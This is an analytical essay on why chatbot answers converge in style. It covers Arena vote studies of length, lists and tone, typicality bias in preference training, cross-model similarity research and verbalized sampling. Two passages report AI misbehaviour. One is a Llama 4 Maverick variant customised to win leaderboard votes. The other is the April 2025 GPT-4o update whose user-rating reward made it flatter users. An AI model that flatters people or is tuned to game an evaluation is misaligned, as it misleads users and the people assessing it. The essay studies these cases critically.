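Voters on Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) compare answers as models write them. For *Does style matter?* (2024), the site's founders at the research group LMSYS studied how much of a model's rank came from presentation. They added four features to the Bradley–Terry formula behind the rankings: length and the numbers of lists, headers and bold phrases. Each feature is measured as the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values, so 20 extra tokens count for much more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one.

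| What the analysis controlled for | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, a coefficient of 0.249 means that the one that is longer by one standardized unit has about a 56% chance of winning. The same advantage in lists gives it less than a 51% chance. Formatting looks more important when length is left out of the analysis, because longer answers tend to have more formatting. The adjustment moved GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

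Arena voters prefer longer answers, while people comparing the rewritten pairs usually chose the shorter version. Both findings can hold because longer answers on Arena often say more, whereas GPT-4o was not allowed to add any content when it lengthened the answers in the pairs. LMSYS notes, in discussing its own analysis, that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better.

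Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, adjusted for part of this difference by having a language model score the accuracy of both answers in about 128,000 English-language comparisons from 2024 and 2025. Accuracy mattered most overall, but when two answers were equally accurate, one that was a standard deviation longer won 60% of the time. An answer with a perfect accuracy score won only 57% of the time against one that scored 7 out of 10. The score doesn't capture completeness, so some of the remaining preference for length may be good judgment.

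The average answer in their data was 800 tokens long and had 13 bold phrases. With so much formatting already, one more list or header made almost no difference to a typical voter. This is compatible with the 90% preference for structure in the rewritten pairs, because those pairs compared a structured answer with one that was meant to be plain.

Fradkin and colleagues also estimate that voters disagree widely about style. The average voter picks an answer with a table over an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, but 42% of voters prefer the answer without the table. About 46% dislike emoji, but only 9% prefer shorter answers.

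Preference training can turn such divided tastes into a uniform style by amplifying the majority preference. Suppose the reference model includes a table half the time. Even with typicality left out of the calculation, a 54% win rate for tables raises that share to about 83% at the optimum when the KL penalty weight β is 0.1. Under the same conditions, the 60% win rate for longer answers turns an even split between long and short answers into 98 to 2.

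French voters show a similar taste for formatting. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a website run by the French government. Among the formatting features, bold type had the strongest association with winning. An increase of one standard deviation in bold type went with 20% higher odds of winning, or 11% after the researchers also adjusted for length and language. When users had written more than once before voting, the adjusted figure was only 3%. Bold type may matter less to people who have read more, but these users chose to continue, so they may already have differed from the others.

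The French data could mean that presentation sways voters regardless of content, or that better models organize their answers more clearly. Zilinskas and colleagues could not tell how much each contributes, and they note that finding out would take an experiment that varies presentation while keeping content fixed. The rewritten pairs come close to such an experiment, and people liked structure itself in those pairs.

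Cheerful answers also win more votes, at least before adjusting for other features. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025) used a language model to classify answers by tone. One example of a very positive answer, responding to a question about an actor's dog, includes "A very specific and delightful question!" and two emojis. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but some of that advantage may arise because cheerful answers are longer or come from better models. In LMArena's regression, the coefficients for tone were far smaller than the one for length. Fradkin and colleagues found that, with accuracy, length and other features held fixed, a positive tone raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to only about 51%.

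Voters don't appear to reward caution either. In the same model, tentative hedging slightly lowered an answer's chance of winning, to just under 48%. If assistants hedge and balance more than users like, the cause is more likely to be developers' guidelines or SFT examples than voters' taste.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. That put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. But users who tried the released model noticed that it didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on the leaderboard. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons, in which its answers were longer and more engaging than the released model's.

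LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta had labeled the version experimental, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customized models. LMArena changed its policies and ranked the released version separately. AI News reported that the released version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That September, it tied for last among 13 models on Scale AI's leaderboard.

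The episode suggests how much a developer can raise a model's rank by tailoring its style to voters. When LMArena later controlled for tone and emoji as well as length and formatting, the experimental version's rank fell. The evidence is limited because Meta released a different version, and the two may have differed in more than style. Still, a preference for familiar text would not have predicted that voters would reward the experimental version's style, which was unusual enough for users to miss it when it was gone.

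### Could chatbot prose have become typical?

Defenders of the typicality account could reply that the assistant style is no longer rare. People read chatbot answers every day and find them posted across the web, and newer base models learn from those pages. Lists with headings may now be typical for both people and these models.

Human writing seems to be changing. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 880,000 texts for *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. Part of the study tracked Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts from 2018 into the ChatGPT era. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, texts in all three collections became more alike in writing complexity, though variety among the abstracts had already been declining. Increases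 in AI-written text also predicted later declines in variety among the stories and abstracts, but not the news articles.

The study's best-known result, a 21–50% reduction in the variance of writing complexity, comes from a separate experiment in which three language models polished 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT. Most combinations of model and instruction reduced the variance while preserving the meaning, but Llama 3 increased the variance by about 23% when correcting the grammar of abstracts. The percentages measure the effect of a model's edits, not how much human writing has changed.

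Even the changes on Reddit and in the news may come partly from people posting text that a chatbot wrote or edited. This makes little difference to a future base model, which trains on the text whoever wrote it, but it matters more for the argument about raters, because people can write with a chatbot's help without coming to like chatbot prose. Sourati and colleagues measured writing and did not test which answers people prefer.

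Votes offer some indirect evidence on whether exposure makes people fonder of the assistant register. If it does, the register's features should win more votes over time. LMArena's coefficient for length was 0.249 in August 2024 and 0.238 in April 2025, and those for lists and bold type also fell slightly. The two analyses controlled for somewhat different features, so the small declines mean little. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* (2025), which covers votes from April to July 2025, again found fairly stable style coefficients. These periods are short, and most voters already knew chatbots well at the start. A better test would show the same pairs of responses to people who use chatbots a lot and people who rarely do, or repeat an old set of comparisons with new raters.

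The reply is more convincing for AI judges, which have seen a lot of chatbot prose and produce it themselves. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. Lists with headings may be typical to an AI judge even if they still aren't to most people.

How researchers measure typicality also matters, because text that a base model rarely writes can still have a high average log-probability per token. Suppose the model opens an answer with a heading only once in a hundred times. That choice lowers the answer's log-probability by 4.6. But lists follow a pattern, and if the log-probability of each of the next 400 tokens is 0.05 higher than in ordinary prose, the answer gains 20. Its average per token is then higher than that of the plain answer. The HelpSteer regression, the main test of typicality bias in human ratings, used such an average,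 so a taste for lists could have shown up as a taste for typical text.

None of this explains how the register began, because the first assistants must have acquired it before their own answers could make it familiar. Exposure to those answers could at most strengthen it after SFT examples or raters' other preferences had established it.

### Which habits typicality explains

Typicality bias best explains habits that a base model already has and that make little difference to an answer's quality. Stock plots and predictable jokes are good examples. Base models have learned from huge numbers of conventional stories, and a rater who sees only one such story has little reason to mark it down for being conventional.

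Safe word choice also fits this explanation, though the French votes make the fit less clear. Zilinskas and colleagues measured how many different words an answer used within each stretch of 50 words. Answers one standard deviation more varied had 16.8% higher odds of winning, a stronger association than that of bold type, so voters evidently don't reward monotonous wording. They may still favor typical wording, because an answer can avoid repeating itself and still choose an expected word every time. The measure may also pick up technical terms that show knowledge of the topic.

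A taste for typical text doesn't explain why assistants write long answers and lists with headings. Voters favor length partly because longer answers often contain more, and people seem to like structure for its own sake. AI judges' preferences contribute more to flattery than human raters' preferences do, at least in the rewritten pairs.

It is less clear whether typicality bias explains vagueness. General statements are probably easier to predict than specific ones, so reward models may score them higher because of a typicality bias that people don't share. Researchers could check this by computing a base model's probability for both versions of each rewritten pair. If the reward models score the vague version higher mostly when it is also the more probable one, typicality would be a likely cause.

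None of these analyses included the closing offer of more help as a feature. The offer may come from SFT examples or from guidelines that call for a helpful tone. Having raters compare the same response with and without it would show whether they care about it.

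## Would every developer be pushed toward the same style?

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* that stock closings, such as the seemingly universal offer of more help, are among the features that differ most from one model to another, even though the same models' answers have much the same overall meaning. This fits poorly with the broadest version of the typicality argument, that ordinary ratings push every developer toward the same narrow way of writing, whatever style it set out to build.

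The derivation by Zhang and colleagues concerns one developer and one base model. Extending it to the whole industry takes four more premises:

- Raters who work for different developers share a sense of what is typical.
- The developers' base models favor roughly the same answers.
- Design goals leave many answers tied on merit, so that typicality can decide between them.
- Nothing later in training outweighs the pull.

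If the first premise fails, and raters at two companies find different things familiar, the same strength of bias can drive their models apart.

### Two developers and three jokes

Suppose again that three jokes are equally funny. The first developer's base model tells jokes A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and the second developer's tells them 30%, 50% and 20% of the time. The total variation distance between the models is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which is 0.20 here. The distance is 0 for identical models and 1 for models that never give the same answer.

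The effect of training on this distance depends on whose sense of typicality enters the reward. In the equation from Zhang and colleagues, typicality is an answer's log-probability under the developer's own reference model, so training raises each model's own probabilities to the power γ. But if raters at both companies share one human standard h, the best model for developer i, among tied answers, is

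π_i(y) ∝ π_base,i(y) · h(y)^(α/β)

The table uses the earlier values of α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 and assumes that the human standard happens to match the first base model.

| | First developer (A, B, C) | Second developer (A, B, C) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 50%, 30%, 20% | 30%, 50%, 20% | 0.20 |
| Each sharpened around its own favorite, γ = 6.7 | 96.6%, 3.2%, 0.2% | 3.2%, 96.6%, 0.2% | 0.93 |
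| Both rewarded by the shared standard, α/β = 5.7 | 96.6%, 3.2%, 0.2% | 91.4%, 8.3%, 0.3% | 0.05 |

The bias is equally strong in the last two rows, but the models in one pair have almost nothing in common, while those in the other are nearly identical.

The shared standard is the more realistic assumption for human raters, who don't know which base model their ratings will help train. It also fits the HelpSteer regression, in which two companies' base models gave similar values of α. But that agreement is an average over thousands of pairs, so the two models could still assign their highest probabilities to different jokes.

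AI judges could push developers toward the same style or toward different ones. Most of the judges that Wataoka and colleagues tested favored text to which they assigned high probability. A developer that uses its own model as the judge may therefore reinforce the style that model already favors, while developers that use the same judge would all train their models toward the style it favors.

A shared standard multiplies the odds of joke A over joke B by the same factor in both models, about 18 in this example. The first model's odds rise from 5:3 to about 31:1, and the second's from 3:5 to about 11:1. The first model's odds are still 2.8 times the second's, as they were before training, and the models look alike only because both now tell joke A nearly every time.

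A weaker pull would therefore leave the models about as far apart as before. The table's exponents also mix per-token and whole-answer units. With matched units and 20-token jokes, α/β is about 0.29 rather than 5.7. At that value, sharpening each model around its own most likely joke raises the distance between models to 0.26, while the shared standard leaves it at 0.21.

The argument works better for whole styles, because small differences in predictability add up over a long answer. Under the earlier figures for 200-token answers, raters' preference for predictable text multiplies the odds of a conventional style over an unusual one by about 31. Suppose one developer's base model writes conventionally 70% of the time and another's does so 30% of the time. After training, they write conventionally about 99% and 93% of the time, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 percentage points to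 about 6.

But the second developer may want an unusual voice and instruct its raters to reward one. If unusual answers would then win 66% of comparisons with equally typical conventional ones, raters would, even with the typicality bias, favor unusual answers as strongly as the bias alone had favored conventional ones. The assistant would then write conventionally about 1% of the time. A low β amplifies a developer's modest design preference as well as a modest bias in the ratings. Ratings can therefore plausibly override design goals only where those goals don't affect which answer raters choose.

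### Evidence for shared answers

The best-known evidence of similarity across companies' models is the study by Jiang and colleagues. For the 25 models it describes in detail, the average similarity between two models' answers to the same question ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some answers shared whole phrases. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe slim iPhone cases with bold designs. Two models also wrote an identical motto for a page about success and wealth, but both were Qwen models from the same company.

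Schaeffer and colleagues considerably weaken the numerical evidence. They found that answers to the same question had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas. The lower end of the similarity range between models falls within that span.

Jiang and colleagues also pooled 1,250 answers to each question and found the 50 that were most alike. These came from about eight different models on average. If every model's answers formed a separate cluster, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that if answers didn't depend on which model wrote them, the 50 would come from about 22 models. Eight is between the two, and nobody has measured what number to expect from 25 writers who think differently.

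The study's main example has a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models. A river appeared in 90.2% of the answers and weaving in 3.3%. This is less variety than two clusters would suggest, but time is an unusually narrow topic. Of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried on newer models, it had the least variety within each model.

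People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may reflect how people write. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected chatbots had written most of them.

*The One-Word Census* compares models with people on much shorter answers. It gave 105 models from more than twenty laboratories 96 requests such as "Name a tree", up to eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees, hammer 95% of the tools and carrot 92% of the vegetables. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total, and the median share for a category's top answer was 58%. When asked to "Pick a word", where almost any English word would do, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

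In 18 of the 20 categories with human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's. Models that didn't give the most common answer often gave the same alternative. For example, 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup were mustard. The one-word format doesn't seem to cause the pattern, since oak led just as strongly when the models could answer at any length.

These results are strong evidence that models from different companies tend to give the same answers, at least when the answers are short. They reveal little about style, because a one-word answer is too short to show any.

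### Where shared favorites come from

Models don't seem to simply repeat the words they have seen most often, so raters' taste could help explain their choices. *The One-Word Census* compared the models' answers with a database of word frequencies and found that their top answer was the most frequent word among their answers in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more frequent word than "carrot" but made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers, and "serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words the models picked. If the models had chosen among their answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would have had an average share of 12% rather than 63%.

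This doesn't rule out typicality, because a word can be rare in general and still be a typical reply to a particular request. People who write about their favorite words may mention "serendipity" far more often than "potato". A better test would compare each base model's probabilities for the answers themselves.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, come closer to that test. They fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors that taught it a sentence format. None of the metaphors covered the five test topics or used the comparisons they expected. The tuned model still clearly favored one comparison for four of the five topics, such as comparing time to a river.

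The researchers then repeated the experiment with one metaphor per topic added to the training examples. When they added the metaphor the model already used most, its share of answers rose to between 48% and 92%. When they added the sixth most common metaphor, its share was 1% to 12%. Metaphors based on food had no effect. After training on a metaphor comparing time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of answers and never to a sandwich.

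Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a shared favorite but not introduce one. Their own results qualify this, because five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor, less than 1% of the training examples, were enough to teach it to the model. A developer can evidently train a model to give an unusual answer to a particular prompt, but can't do so separately for every prompt a user might type.

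This supports the premise that base models favor certain outputs before raters see anything. It gives weaker support to the premise that different base models favor the same ones, since the fine-tuning experiments used a single base model. The river example suggests that they might, because it is the output favored most by Llama and also by finished models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

It is harder to show that raters share the same taste. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 judgments for each of 500 pairs of answers and found that raters often disagreed about which answer was better. For some pairs, the votes were split almost evenly among the options. This disagreement is compatible with a shared bias as large as the one in the HelpSteer data, since a 59–41 split is also fairly even. But it means typicality can explain only a small part of any one rater's choices.

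The same study compared reward models' scores with average human ratings. The correlation was noticeably lower among answers that people rated about equally, and among answers that people disagreed about. Some of that decline is inevitable, because when the human averages differ very little, random variation makes up more of the differences, and even a good reward model will correlate with them less well.

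The common-pull argument depends on how reward models rank answers that people consider equal. Different developers' reward models will push assistants together if they all score the familiar answer higher, but apart if their errors are unrelated. *The One-Word Census* cites Jiang and colleagues as showing that reward models and AI judges favor the most common outputs, but the correlations with human ratings don't test this.

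American and Chinese laboratories probably employ different raters, so their models offer a rough natural comparison. In the census, models from the two countries were almost equally close to the overall pattern of answers. Either the raters share a taste, or the agreement has another cause, such as similar pretraining text or training examples copied from one another's models.

### Changes from 2023 to 2026

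If every developer is under the same pressure, models may grow more alike as training methods improve. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, looked for this trend in 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. They used the 100 open-ended questions from Jiang and colleagues and a psychological test that involves thinking of unusual uses for ten common objects, such as a shoe or a hammer.

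The study grouped the models into nine release periods and compared answers from different providers within each period. On the object test, the average embedding distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the open-ended questions, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Both distances fell in all 1,000 repetitions of the analysis, each of which randomly chose one model to represent each provider in each period, so the declines don't depend on a few models. But the object test used only ten objects, and the repetitions don't show how much its result depends on which objects were chosen.

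Models' outputs can become more similar on average without the models converging, because each model becomes more repetitive. Suppose two models both tell the same three jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, so their jokes match 38% of the time. If squaring and renormalizing the probabilities changes both models to 66%, 24% and 11%, their jokes match 50% of the time, even though the models' probabilities were already identical before the change.

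Cosine distance has the same property, and the two effects can be separated exactly. For two models answering the same prompt,

distance between models − average distance within models = ½ × (squared distance between their average vectors)

Only the right-hand side measures how far apart the models' typical answers are. Patel and colleagues collected one answer per model to each prompt, so they couldn't calculate the distance between answers from the same model. Their trend may reflect convergence between companies, more repetition within each company's models, or both.

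In the census, successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave answers closer to the common ones over the same years, while the newest generation of Claude moved away from them. Across all the major providers, there was no clear trend once the analysis accounted for whether a model was a small, fast version or a large one.

### Similar content, different manner

Qiu and colleagues measured repetition separately from similarity between models, and content separately from form. Their 25 measures ranged from overall meaning and sentence structure to headers, punctuation and stock phrases. The 18 models included one release a year from 2024 to 2026 from each of five open families (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite), plus small models from DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. The researchers removed any style instructions from 279 questions, and each model gave at least 30 usable answers to each question.

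They first checked what people mean when they call two answers similar. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers, with three people rating each pair. Ratings of overall similarity depended mostly on meaning, but form also mattered when meaning was held fixed. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with people's ratings of similarity in meaning, but only at 0.14 with their ratings of similarity in form. A method that matched the answers sentence by sentence did better on meaning, at 0.61.

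One pair of answers shows how an embedding can miss a difference. Both explained what a linear graph is, and their embedding similarity was 0.85. But one correctly allowed the two endpoints to have a single connection, while the other required every point to have two, which describes a loop. People rated the pair 2 out of 5 for overall similarity and 1 out of 5 for form.

The table shows some of the results. The first three columns give the average distance between two answers from the same model, from different models, and from randomly chosen models and questions. For headers, lists, openings and closings, the distance is how often only one of the two answers has the feature. The last column covers only the five open families.

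| Feature | Same model | Different models | Random pair | Change between models, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embedding) | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | −10.0% |
| Content, sentence by sentence | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | +9.6% |
| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | +1.2% |
| Use of lists | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.368 | −39.8% |
| Use of headers | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | +8.0% (not significant) |
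| Stock opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | +85.1% |
| Stock closing | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | +169.0% |
| Vocabulary richness | 21.57 | 38.18 | 46.46 | +78.0% |

Answers from two different models are nearly as close in overall meaning as two answers from the same model, but their wording overlaps much less. In 10% of pairs from the same model, one answer has a stock closing and the other doesn't. This happens in 30% of pairs from different models, almost as often as in random pairs.

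Qiu and colleagues turn these distances into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that different models are as alike as one model is to itself. Overall meaning scores 0.905 and closings score 0.101. Closings score low partly because of how the score works. Whether an answer ends with an offer of help probably depends much more on the model than on the question, so two models answering the same question will differ about as often as a random pair. In the raw figures, two different models still agree about the closing 70% of the time.

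Distances within models changed significantly on 22 of the 25 measures and fell on 17 of those, so newer models repeat themselves more. Distances between models changed significantly on 21 measures, but rose on 14 of those. For example, each model became more consistent in its choice of common or rare words, while the models moved further apart.

Counting the measures gives a stock closing the same weight as the meaning of the whole answer, so 14 out of 21 doesn't mean that models became less alike overall. The 10% fall in overall distance may matter more than all the changes in openings and closings to a user who wants fresh ideas, but less to a developer who wants a recognizable voice.

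The evidence conflicts even on meaning, since the overall distance between models fell but the sentence-level distance rose. Length may be one reason. Differences in length between models grew by 31.5%, and a longer answer contains sentences that have no counterpart in a shorter one. Two models could then share a central idea more often and still match less well sentence by sentence.

The 169% figure also rests on only five model families, which give ten pairs per year. If none of the five models used stock closings and one then began using them every time, four of the ten pairs would go from matching to differing. A policy change at one or two developers could therefore produce most of the increase. Qiu and colleagues tested significance by resampling questions rather than models, so their intervals don't cover this uncertainty.

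Lists are an important exception to the divergence in form. The models became considerably more alike in whether they use lists and how many items they include. Raters also reward lists, so this is the trend in form that best fits the idea of rater preferences pulling models toward the same style, though that pull need not come from a taste for typical text.

### Preference training and the distance between models

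Qiu and colleagues also followed two assistants, Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, through training. The average embedding distance between them was 0.252 after SFT, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. DPO cut the distance by almost a third. The two models' answers also grew closer in wording and in sentence-level content.

Conventions of form followed a different pattern. Differences in openings, closings and headers became pronounced during SFT and had grown further by the end of training. Differences in the number of list items shrank, while differences in vocabulary richness grew during DPO and then declined.

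The fall from 0.252 to 0.172 is the most direct evidence here that preference training makes two assistants' answers more alike. However, it involves only one pair of models, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. Their base models differ, since Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama, but the Allen Institute for AI trained both assistants and designed both sets of training data, so the result can't show that independent developers would converge. Olmo 3's preference pairs were also largely synthetic, so human raters' taste isn't an obvious cause.

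Some of the fall must also come from each model repeating itself more, by the same arithmetic as with the three jokes. Fortier and colleagues found that most within-model similarity in the same two families was already present after SFT and increased only modestly later, so repetition may explain only part of the change during DPO.

The census instead found that, in the three open training pipelines it examined, SFT moved models the most toward the answers that other models give, and later stages changed little. The two studies may disagree about DPO because the census used one-word answers, which can reveal a shift in a model's favorite ideas but not in how it develops them over several paragraphs.

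### Names, topics and fingerprints

Models can share a tendency to overuse one character name in fiction without all overusing the same name. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) draws on 44,782 stories from 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. When the models chose names freely, a typical model gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its named characters.

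The most common name differed from model to model. Gemma 3 27B often chose Tiber, Qwen 3.6 35B chose Elara, and both Ministral 3 14B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite chose Elias. But the models' choices overlapped, and Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in all four languages. Cross-model similarity is therefore lower for names than for trees or tools, but much higher than it would be if each model used a different set of names.

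These favorites are not the names people encounter most in life. The five most common generated names did not overlap with the five most popular in the civil registry, except in French, where Léo led both lists. Léo made up 16.6% of the generated characters but 0.7% of births. A rater who liked familiar names would have little reason to favor Elara over Emma. The names don't refute the typicality account, because a base model might still give Elara a high probability in a fantasy story. But they fit it less well than the carrot does.

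Assistants may also share a style because they were trained on the same examples. According to Mozo Quesada and colleagues, Sil Hamilton and David Mimno traced a recurring story about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's fine-tuning data. If several developers use the same public datasets, or stories written by the same model, their assistants can end up with the same characters even if no rater preferred them.

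Model families also write about different things when the prompt leaves the subject open. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found that Llama's literary output included a good deal of fantasy, while OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS wrote almost none. Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions, perhaps because it was trained on many of them.

Such habits help identify a text's source. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) could still detect differences between models after suppressing obvious cues and paraphrasing the text. They could also distinguish versions of the same base model with different lightweight fine-tuning. The models could still be very similar, because a classifier needs only a small, consistent difference. For example, two assistants that always gave the same advice would be easy to tell apart if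 only one used semicolons.

The differences may be narrowing, though. *Beyond Via* (2026), a study of academic writing, reported signs of this after testing how well a classifier could tell apart texts from different models.

A model's developer doesn't always predict its wording. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared models' explanations of answers to a statistics exam. Word similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.509 between models from the same developer and 0.481 between models from different developers. OpenAI's models resembled Anthropic's as much as they resembled one another. Exam explanations have to use the same technical terms, which leaves little room for a developer's style to show.

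### Design goals in practice

Developers publish goals for how their assistants should behave. OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec, which describes the conduct it wants from its models, in 2024. By February 2025, the document included an instruction not to flatter users. In June 2024, Anthropic described a method it calls character training. Claude writes messages relevant to a trait, such as curiosity, then writes several answers to each and ranks them by how well they fit the trait. Anthropic trains a preference model on those rankings.

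Character training changes the premises of the argument. The developer's own model makes the comparisons using a written description of the character, so ordinary raters' taste doesn't directly affect them. Claude may still favor text it finds familiar, but this bias would tend to make the model more like itself rather than more like its competitors.

Goals like these mostly concern manner and values. A developer may want a model to be concise or candid, but that doesn't determine which tree it names or what it compares time to. Many answers therefore remain tied on content, while the goals break some of the ties on style. That would produce roughly the pattern Qiu and colleagues found, similar ideas expressed in different styles. Their study doesn't test this explanation, and differences in SFT examples could produce the same pattern without any deliberate goal.

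The census scored each model, in bits, by how improbable its answers were given the other models' answers. Six models that developers or hobbyists had tuned for particular personas averaged 2.50 bits, compared with 1.54 for models from the leading American laboratories. Each extra bit means that the answers were half as likely on average, so the persona models' answers were about half as likely as those from the leading laboratories' models.

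But most of the highest-scoring models moved back toward the common answers when the study used each model's most probable answer instead of a random sample. Their training seems to have left a wider range of answers likely to be sampled without changing the most probable one. Many also had lighter post-training than the mainstream assistants, so the persona itself may not explain their high scores.

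Mainstream models can depart consistently from the common answers. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight attempts, while Claude Sonnet 5, from the same generation, stayed much closer to the common answers. The same company can evidently produce models with noticeably different favorites. There is no sign that Anthropic intended this difference, and it had reversed by the next pair of releases.

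Selectable personalities are a more deliberate attempt at variety. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it let ChatGPT users choose among styles such as Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. A model that can adopt all of these can clearly still write in more than one style. But the setting changes little for people who keep the default, and the Cynic and Nerd styles could still produce the same coffee joke. Comparing the ideas in their answers, as well as the tone, would show how much variety the setting adds.

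A few months earlier, OpenAI had seen how feedback can work against a stated aim. On April 25, 2025, it finished rolling out a GPT-4o update that made the model conspicuously flattering. Users complained, and the company began withdrawing the update on April 28. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its standard evaluations and user trials looked good.

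This is good evidence that ratings can pull an assistant away from its developer's published goals, but poor evidence for typicality bias, since nothing suggests that users preferred the flattering answers because they were familiar. The people in the rewritten-answer study were evenly split on flattery, but they were reading praise meant for someone else, while ChatGPT users were rating praise of themselves.

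The withdrawal also counts against the strongest version of the claim, because OpenAI noticed the result and reversed it. It could act quickly because flattery is obvious in a single conversation. An assistant that tells everyone the same joke is harder to notice, because most users will ask for a joke only once.

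## Can prompting or sampling bring the variety back?

Zhang and colleagues propose restoring variety with verbalized sampling, a prompt that asks the model for several answers at once, such as five jokes about coffee, and a probability for each. The method needs no training or access to the model's internals, so it works in an ordinary chat window. They report that it makes creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for a single answer does. Asking for a list without probabilities gives much of the same benefit, but neither prompt changes the answers people get when they ask for just one joke.

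### How verbalized sampling works

The ready-made version is a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. The instructions are to answer every query with five possible responses, give each a numeric probability, and sample them at random from the full distribution. The user then types an ordinary request, such as "Write a short story about a bear." To get a single story, the user or a program picks one of the five at random, either with equal chances or in proportion to the stated probabilities.

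In one example from the paper, the model listed five coffee jokes with probabilities of 0.15, 0.12, 0.07, 0.07 and 0.06. These add up to 0.47, which leaves more than half of the distribution for jokes the model didn't list. Dividing each probability by 0.47 gives the chances for a weighted draw, from 32% for the most likely joke to 13% for the least likely. Two weighted draws would produce the same joke 23% of the time, compared with 20% if each joke were equally likely, so the weighting hardly changes how often jokes repeat in this example.

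Users can also ask only for responses with a probability below some threshold, such as 0.10. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the threshold in steps from 1 to 0.001, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote more varied poems, stories and jokes. Five jokes that each have a probability below 0.001 would together cover less than 0.5% of the distribution. A model is unlikely to be able to estimate the probability of its own jokes that precisely, so the threshold probably works as a request for something unusual.

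In the step-by-step variant, the model reasons before it writes its five responses. In the other variant, multi-turn, the user asks for five responses and then five more in the same conversation, where the model can see what it has already written.

Longer lists are more varied, but Zhang and colleagues noticed that quality falls when the model writes too many answers at once. They used lists of five for creative writing and twenty for short factual answers. The method is also slower and costs more, since the model writes five stories for a person who wants one.

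### Three prompts, three modes

The theory behind the method is that different prompts collapse to different modes. Zhang and colleagues assume the extreme case, a model so collapsed that it always gives its single most likely response to a prompt. They then work out what a user would get from each kind of request:

- A request for one joke always returns the base model's most likely joke.
- A request for five jokes always returns the same list. Picking from it at random gives each joke a 20% chance.
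- A request for five jokes with probabilities always returns the same list and the same numbers. A weighted draw gives each joke its stated probability.

A list with probabilities can therefore represent any distribution if it is long enough and the probabilities are right. The proof recovers the base model's distribution by assuming that the list contains every possible answer and that each stated probability equals the base model's. So it shows that some response would restore the base model's variety, but not that a collapsed model would give that response.

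Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose how accurate the model is in their construction, and add that if every stated probability is within ε of the base model's, the final distribution will be too. This guarantee is useful for the fifty US states, where an error of 0.01 is small, but it is of little use for stories. The base model's probability for any particular story is practically zero, so a model that states 0.12 is off by about 0.12.

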